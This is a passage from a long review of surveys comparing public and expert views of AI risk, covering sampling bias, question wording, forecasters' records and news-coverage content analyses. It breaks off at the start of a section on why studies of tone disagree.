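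Profession explains little of this. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few of them were statistically significant. That comparison covers the first three surveys, which dealt mainly with AI progress and adoption, so the four groups may still differ on the risk of catastrophe. The larger divide is between people who work on existential risk and everyone else, and they also differ on timing. The median summit respondent expected an even chance that AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that can outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century.

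People who study a danger full time may know more about it, but most chose the job because they already thought the danger was serious. The summit's organisers acknowledged this selection. One commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had invited people who shared an outlook, recommended essays by some of its best-known advocates, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many of those invited had formed their views long before, and that a meeting about existential risk will naturally attract people worried about it. These points are compatible, and both are reasons not to read 25% as the view of AI experts in general.

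Like the public, experts separate worry from probability. Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24, although it ranked twentieth for severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% of the experts chose them, so experts share no single top worry that public concern could match.

### Response bias and wording

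Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate worry in the field. In January 2024, *Scientific American* published an article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". In it, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who expect AI to end in disaster.

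AI Impacts answers the charge of response bias in an FAQ about its methods. It selects researchers by where they have published, regardless of their opinions, and its invitation reveals little about the specific topics. It also pays respondents, which gives those without strong views a reason to take part. These steps should reduce the bias among researchers who had never heard of the survey. They help less with people like Dietterich, who knew what kind of questions to expect, and by 2023 the survey was well known. The charge that the questions lean towards disaster is weaker for the 5% figure, because that question offered good outcomes as well as bad ones. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

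Older surveys show that response bias can run in either direction. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which researchers working on AI theory were both more likely to respond and more worried about AI's harms. In AI Impacts' first survey, respondents had less experience and fewer citations than non-respondents.

LEAP has the same problem and more data to examine it. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on its invitation lists completed a survey. That is half the AI Impacts rate, though LEAP asked for a much longer commitment. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a major danger. Their definition of a tie was broad and included anyone working on AI safety. Staff of leading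 AI companies were under-represented, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

The researchers then gave less weight to the over-represented groups and more to the others, and the overall results hardly changed. This is good evidence that the panel's makeup didn't skew LEAP's forecasts of AI progress. The evidence is weaker for the catastrophe estimates, because the check covered only the first three surveys and the catastrophe questions came later. Effective Altruists would be likely to differ from other experts on those questions. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the economists who ignored the invitation think less about AI risk than those who accepted.

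Wording may matter as much as selection. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the combined answer was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Estimates of low probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 test by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. That test did not involve AI specialists, who may be less easily swayed. Still, the difference between an expert median of 2% and one of 5% is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion if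 the two surveys collected their answers in different ways.

### The experts' forecasting record

Researchers cannot yet check the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2100, but they can check the same participants' forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants underestimated that progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three other measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

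Outcomes given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so a single surprise of this size would not be remarkable. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence of error, although the four scores rose for related reasons and are not independent tests. The forecasters did not always underrate new technology, since the median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the true figure was about 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The group median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual, which is a reason to prefer medians to any one expert's opinion.

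The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run warnings to trust, but it found no significant relationship between forecasters' overall short-run accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. The superforecasters' worse performance on AI progress therefore does not settle whether 2% or 12% was the better estimate of catastrophe.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with results. The median LEAP expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven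 famous mathematics questions with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. LEAP's experts came closer. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, although a quarter of them put the chance below 30%.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in this conclusion. But he is also on the LEAP panel and criticizes his own forecasts, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

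Forecasts for a single year ahead look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. For the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's explanation of his own early mistakes would fit both sets of results. AI progress sped up in 2024, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. This produces a small error over one year that grows large over five.

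Forecasters did better on AI's effects on society than on its abilities. Most expected no large change in employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The experts' clearest errors concern AI's abilities, which are only part of what a risk estimate has to cover. A catastrophe also depends on how people use AI and respond to it.

Those errors affect which of LEAP's conditional estimates is more relevant. In the panel's original description of the slow scenario, AI in 2030 would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. AI had passed that point in mathematics by autumn 2026. Other parts of the scenario, such as clumsy household robots, may still prove accurate, but the slow scenario, which the 2% estimate assumes, is now less likely than it was when the experts gave that estimate.

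### Whether expert risk estimates have risen

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely extremely bad outcomes were. The median answer was 5% each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from about 48% to about 38%, though the 2023 survey included more conferences and journals, which may explain some of the fall. But over the same year, researchers' forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

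These two surveys were conducted before and after the 14-point jump in the Pew Research Center's measure of public concern. The typical researcher's risk estimate did not rise between them, so the public cannot have been responding to a rise in that estimate. People may still have been responding to particular experts, since several famous researchers began warning about extinction in the first half of 2023. A survey's median would not show that a few prominent people had become more outspoken.

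AI Impacts has published the results of its December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which produced the 2054 forecast. Even that survey took place too early to show how experts reacted to AI progress in 2025 and 2026.

LEAP has so far reported repeat results for one question, which asks members to forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. The somewhat larger effects that experts now expect could be good or bad, and 58% of the experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

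The 2026 questions about catastrophe could become the best evidence if the institute asks them again. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating earlier questions in the panel's second year. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, so the comparison would need to include only people who answered both times. Otherwise, if the less worried members leave first, the median will rise without anyone having changed their mind.

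## Surveys that ask the public and experts the same questions

A few organisations have asked the public and experts the same questions at about the same time. This makes their answers easier to compare than those from a public poll and an expert survey run in different years, which can differ because of wording and timing as well as opinion.

### Mood and specific worries

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The adults belonged to the Pew Research Center's random panel and answered in August 2024, while the experts answered between August and October. The researchers found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

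Fifty-one percent of the public were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Seventeen percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. About three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally. Among the public, 24% thought so, 43% expected it to harm them and a third were unsure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people are willing to use AI for daily chores but remain concerned about its effect on society.

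Experts are at least as concerned as the public about some problems. McClain and colleagues also asked about specific problems, and the shares who were extremely or very concerned about four of them are below.

| Problem | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

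The public and experts both put inaccurate information first, so they rank their worries in partly the same order. But the public's four figures span only 11 points, while the experts' span 45. Much of the difference in how the two groups feel about AI seems to come from jobs and human relationships, and little from AI's errors.

The public was more likely than the experts to expect fewer jobs overall (64% against 39%), but the experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

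The public and the experts gave the most similar answers about the control of AI. About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts worried more that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Most experts held this view even though experts were more excited about AI than the public was. Slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop it responsibly. Distrust of companies was much more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those in private business (39%).

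### The probability of a major harm

Pew's questions measure concern and general expectations. The best recent source of risk estimates from both the public and experts is LEAP, which also puts the same questions to superforecasters. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. A few weeks earlier, it had asked them about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years and about its future abilities.

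| LEAP question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting a positive effect on the United States | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Median probability of the harmful event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The public feels gloomier than the experts but thinks this harm is less likely. Superforecasters are the most hopeful of the three groups, yet they give the harm the highest probability. This pattern appears within LEAP alone, so it does not depend on combining Pew's mood questions with LEAP's probabilities.

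The answers are less contradictory than they look, because someone can think a deadly AI accident likely and still expect AI to do much more good than harm. An AI error that brought down a single airliner would probably meet the 50-death threshold, and the question covers nearly 25 years. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

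The finding may not apply to larger disasters. The institute's summary gives experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe, but a public median only for the smaller event. Superforecasters were less hopeful than experts on the 50-death question, but more hopeful about catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. The order of the groups can therefore change with the size of the harm, so the public's 35% is a poor guide to how likely it would consider the death of a tenth of humanity.

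LEAP also asked whether AI would make people better or worse at several things. Far fewer of the public than of the experts expected people to improve at problem-solving (48.6% versus 72.7%) and at making difficult decisions (36.9% versus 58.3%). But about two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's survey, by contrast, the public was 20 points more likely than experts to be highly concerned about human connection. Experts may have become more pessimistic since 2024, or the two panels may differ. Experts may also expect this harm about as often as the public does but mind it less.

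### Expected capability

The public may estimate less harm partly because it expects less of the technology. The eight-hour question in the table uses a measure from METR, which times human experts on software tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The public's median date for AI to reach eight hours was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

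People who expect AI to improve slowly can consistently give a low estimate of harm. LEAP's experts also link harm to the speed of progress, and put the chance of catastrophe several times higher if progress is rapid. The public's 35% might therefore reflect doubt about AI's power more than confidence in its safety. Researchers could test this by checking whether members of the public who expect faster progress also give higher estimates of harm.

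The three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could do tasks of 1.5 hours at METR's 80% standard. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast.

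The public's two median answers imply that AI progress will slow sharply, taking about a decade to go from three-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. Few people would have worked this out while answering, and the median respondent may not be the same person on both questions. Still, the medians suggest that the public's long-range forecasts are low because people don't project recent progress very far ahead, not because they misjudge what AI can do now.

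### Change over nine months

LEAP also offers the most direct test so far of whether the public's views move with those of experts. Both groups answered its repeated question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which uses the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point Technological Richter Scale.

The public's average forecast rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The public's increase was about a third of the experts', so its forecast tracked the change in theirs weakly at best. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

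One interval is not enough to show whether public alarm follows expert estimates or news coverage. The ten-point scale measures importance rather than danger, and a rise of 0.07 is small enough that public opinion may not have changed at all. Nine months may also be too short to detect an effect if expert opinion reaches the public slowly, through the press or conversation.

### Anthropic's staff and US adults

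A newer study shows an even larger difference in how capable the public and experts expect AI to become, although its experts are an unusual group. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and to staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

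*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives more detail on the methods. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 staff from all departments in the same month. Anthropic's researchers chose staff because they build and use advanced AI every day. Staff also earn their living from AI, and many presumably joined because they already expected it to become powerful. Their answers show what people close to the technology expect, but are not a neutral standard for judging the public.

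Another difference in method makes the gap look smaller than it was. Between 12% and 21% of US adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

As in LEAP, the groups agreed much more about the present than the future. According to Park, they gave similar answers about what AI can already do but differed in their experience of using it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median answers implied US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. Respondents did not predict these growth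 rates themselves, so the figures also depend on the model.

The unemployment result is the most useful for explaining public alarm. Among both the public and staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong in the two groups. The researchers concluded that the groups probably have similar theories of how AI affects the labour market but different experiences of what AI can do. If so, persuading the public that staff are right about AI's abilities could make people more worried about jobs. This is a guess, though, because the survey compared different people at one time and didn't track how anyone's views changed.

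Public expectations can change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, a five-point change is unlikely to be due to chance alone. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, published that month, may have impressed some respondents. Anthropic polled its staff only in August, so there is no way to tell whether their expectations also rose.

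### How sampling and wording change the gap

Pew and LEAP both asked whether AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public said it would, a gap of 39 points. In LEAP's, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public said so, a gap of about 15 points. The expert figures are close even though the two organisations found their experts in different ways, so the gaps differ mainly because the public figures do.

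The gap of almost two years between the surveys is unlikely to explain their different results. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also used a random sample, found a figure of 18%, almost the same as Pew's from 2024 and well below LEAP's from a few months earlier.

The difference in samples is a better explanation. LEAP's public group of about 1,400 people consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for their unusual interest in such studies. Pew used its random panel instead.

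Wording could also contribute, since a small change to YouGov's answer options in March 2026 nearly doubled the share of Americans who were positive about AI. Answer options probably have more effect on people without firm opinions, who are more common among the public than among experts, so wording could be the main cause even if the experts' answers didn't shift as well.

The public's 35% estimate of a major harm might have been higher or lower if the sample had been less optimistic, like Pew's. Less optimistic people might be expected to give higher probabilities, but across LEAP's three groups, the more optimistic groups gave higher ones. The gap between public and expert estimates could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears.

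The expert samples have their own biases. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Experts were more positive than the public among both men (63% against 22%) and women (36% against 12%).

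### Percentages, odds and very small risks

Answers about human extinction depend far more on how researchers ask. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the full report on the tournament, includes the results, and Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains them in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

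When people answered in percentages, their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and experts (6% and 3%). The public's view in a short survey seemed much the same as the forecasters' view after months of argument. A separate online study of 395 Americans, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years.

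The institute then showed the same people eight to ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before, and their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The researchers changed two things at once, so the result does not show whether the odds format or the examples mattered more. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post releasing the institute's report. One suggested that people mostly see percentages used for events with a fair chance of happening, and long odds used for lotteries. A person who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely might then write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other, and mean the same thing by both. Another reader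 thought the examples would have the larger effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by pairing odds with likelier examples, such as the roll of a die, and percentages with very unlikely ones.

Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she decided that stings probably killed slightly more people than lightning did.

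The lower extinction estimates may not be more accurate. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "as unlikely as possible." Karger also recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when a journalist asked about extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%. People who call themselves optimists can still give estimates that many worried experts would find high.

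The institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An institute employee in the online discussion expected a smaller effect on them, because many experts had already thought the question through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem replied that even a much smaller effect could change expert estimates a thousandfold. Until someone tries the second format on experts, comparing the public's 1 in 30 million with the experts' 3% would be unfair, and the close match in percentages may only show that both groups choose small round numbers.

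LEAP's 50-death question is less prone to this problem because all three groups gave probabilities in the middle of the scale, where people have more practice with percentages.

### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the experts' answers but not the superforecasters'. In the rows on capability and importance, a higher or earlier forecast does not by itself indicate worry.

| Survey and question | Public | Experts | More worried group |
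|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024: more concerned than excited | 51% | 15% | Public |
| Pew, 2024: positive effect on the country | 17% | 56% | Public |
| LEAP, 2026: positive effect on the country | 42.0% | 57.5% | Public, by less |
| Pew, 2024: fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% | Public |
| Pew, 2024: fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | Experts |
| Pew, 2024: highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | About equal |
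| Pew, 2024: highly concerned about human connection | 57% | 37% | Public |
| LEAP, 2026: people will become worse at relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | About equal |
| Pew, 2024: more worried about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% | About equal |
| LEAP, 2026: AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% | Experts |
| Tournament, 2022: extinction from AI by 2100, in percentages | 2% | 3% | About equal, but depends on format |
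| LEAP, 2026: AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | Not a measure of worry |
| LEAP, 2025 to 2026: change in AI's expected importance | +0.07 | +0.20 | Not a measure of worry |
| Anthropic, 2026: Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% (staff) | Not a measure of worry |

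## Measurements of how news coverage of AI has changed

To compare public alarm with news coverage, researchers use *content analysis*, which means sorting a large set of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. They measure the amount of coverage, its tone and the risks it names, which can change independently. Agenda-setting theory makes predictions about the amount of coverage, and framing theory about its tone and choice of risks.

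### How a content analysis works

Studies of AI news coverage differ in which outlets they sample. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) uses articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American outlets are the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) wanted the news that most people see, so they started with the 25 most visited news sites and removed those that require a subscription. This excluded the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* but kept Fox News, the BBC and the *Daily Mail*.

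Piper and Pearman's search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, including false matches such as "Air India". To filter out irrelevant articles, they asked a language model, GPT-4o, for the three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 where AI was one of them. On 100 articles they had sorted by hand, this method had an F1 score of 0.85. An F1 score combines the share of selected articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that are selected, and a perfect score is 1.

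Researchers then label the tone or frame of each article. Human readers are slow, so studies that rely on them are usually small. A dictionary method counts words from a list, such as "threat" or "fraud", and can process millions of articles, but it makes crude mistakes, such as counting a story about AI catching fraudsters as bad news about AI. A language model can take the whole article into account, but its answer depends on how the prompt is worded. Piper and Pearman therefore used two models and eight versions of their prompts.

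In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find groups of words with related meanings in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, rather than choosing labels in advance. They then read the most typical texts for each group. This method can reveal topics that nobody thought to look for, although someone still has to decide what each group means.

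The last step is to check the software's labels. Two people label the same sample separately, and how well they agree shows whether the categories are clear. The researchers then compare the software's labels with the human ones. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), two of the researchers sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm from AI and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4o's F1 score on the same descriptions was only 0.60. The researchers dropped six of their twelve risk categories because GPT-4o missed too many examples of them.

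### The amount of coverage

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. In their abstract, they report a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average in the paper rose just over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

The smaller figure is more credible because a separate count came close to it. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo counted headlines about AI in ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months. The total rose about fivefold, from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it. Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase. However, image generators such as DALL-E 2 had already raised coverage in mid-2022, so a comparison with an earlier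 year would probably show a larger rise.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covered a longer period, counting 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream online media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. The monthly number stayed below 1,000 throughout 2022 and was twelve times higher by June 2023. Coverage rose in January 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and again in May, when the European Parliament was agreeing its position on new AI rules. It peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025.

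Part of this rise and fall may reflect changes in journalists' vocabulary. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues searched headlines and opening lines for phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model", but not for "ChatGPT" or, in English, "AI" alone. The count would rise as journalists learned the phrase "generative AI" and fall if they went back to "AI". Still, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, also found a gradual decline in mid-2025, after increases in October 2024 and January 2025.

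The surge in coverage overlaps with the jump in concern that the Pew Research Center measured between December 2022 and August 2023. But Pew's figure stayed near 50% when coverage of generative AI fell. If the surge did raise concern, the decline has not reversed the effect.

### Changes in tone after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues measured how often the news linked AI with danger, using software that matches words to types of situation, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related match rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% afterward. Warnings became about three times as common relative to the other types of situation the software detected.

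These matches could present AI as either the danger or the protection against it, so two coders read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One found that the share presenting AI as the source of danger rose from 35% to 64%, and the other found that it rose from 31% to 67.5%. Many of the new sentences concerned specific abuses, such as cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud. References to vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled. These percentages cover only sentences that mentioned some danger, so they don't mean that most AI coverage was alarming.

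Growth in coverage did more than the change in tone to increase the number of warnings about AI that a general news reader could have seen. Based on the monthly averages, articles with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If their share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317.

Headlines also became more negative after the launch, with negative sentiment rising by 59% and positive sentiment falling by 26%, according to Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom*. They also built an index of "AI anxiety", which is higher when headlines portray AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers but fell by 7% in national ones.

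### North American coverage compared with other regions

Piper and Pearman asked whether North American journalists are especially negative about AI or negative in general. For comparison, they sampled 1,000 articles per region that their filter had rejected as not mainly about AI. The table gives their estimates of the share of negative articles.

| Type of article | North America | China, India and the Middle East |
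|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Not mainly about AI | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from other regions, but less likely to be negative than North American articles on other topics. Even in North America, about two-thirds of AI articles were neutral or positive. Articles that involved politics were the most negative, while those about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more favourable.

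The two language models also summarized the moral of each story in a sentence and then in a few keywords. "Skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed" were more typical of North American articles, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere. Piper and Pearman counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 terms, such as "risk", "privacy" or "trust". On this measure, North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. Among articles with the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

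The gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when each newspaper was left out of the analysis in turn, so no single newspaper accounts for it. The gap did vary by region after the adjustment. Chinese and Indian newspapers were still less cautionary than North American ones, while Middle Eastern newspapers no longer differed detectably.

Piper and Pearman conclude that most of the extra caution reflects a general negativity in North American news. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Their comparison articles all came from a search for AI, so they are not a random sample of other news. The tone prompts in the appendix are also about how *AI* is represented in the story. If the models rated the comparison articles on that too, the 40.8% describes the tone of passing references to AI, not the general tone of the news.

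The adjustment for tone is also hard to interpret. Stories with a lesson about AI's risks usually present AI negatively, so comparing only articles with the same tone would shrink the gap whatever its cause. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes.

The basic regional difference in tone still holds. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) summarises a 12-country comparison by other researchers that also found more negative coverage in the global north than in the global south.

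### The risks that the news names

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues gives the clearest figure for coverage of existential risk. They collected 42,853 articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to identify those that mentioned negative effects of AI, which came to 16,312. The table shows how many of those 16,312 articles mentioned each type of risk. One article can count under several types.

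| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting negative effects |
|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including overreliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
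| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, appearing in 7.2% of the articles reporting negative effects worldwide and 6.7% of those in North America. It might rank lower on a full list, because Allaham and colleagues dropped six other categories, some of which may have been more common. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample, including those that reported no harm.

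Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, also rose after ChatGPT's launch, from 15 to 100. These articles made up about 1.9% of AI coverage both before and after the launch, so their number rose because AI coverage grew overall.

These shares are small compared with the 46% of Americans who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Either a few prominent stories can have a large effect, or much of this concern does not come from the amount of news about extinction. The ranking of risks in the news is harder to compare with public opinion because the categories differ from those in the polls, but jobs and false information are prominent in both.

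Outlets with different politics emphasise different risks. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of articles about negative effects from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines the United States more closely, using 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. It uses seven risk categories from a database compiled at MIT, and GPT-4o's labels matched human ones much better than in the 27-country study, with an F1 score of 0.90. The table shows four of the categories.

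| Type of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Articles in the same category could cover quite different complaints. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Readers of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets could therefore both worry about biased AI but want opposite remedies.

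Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about extinction and loss of control when they covered AI safety, while left-leaning ones focused on systems that were unreliable or had weak safeguards. The evidence for this contrast comes from examples, because the MIT categories combine extinction with ordinary failures. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, and Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve articles behind paywalls.

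### Why studies of tone disagree

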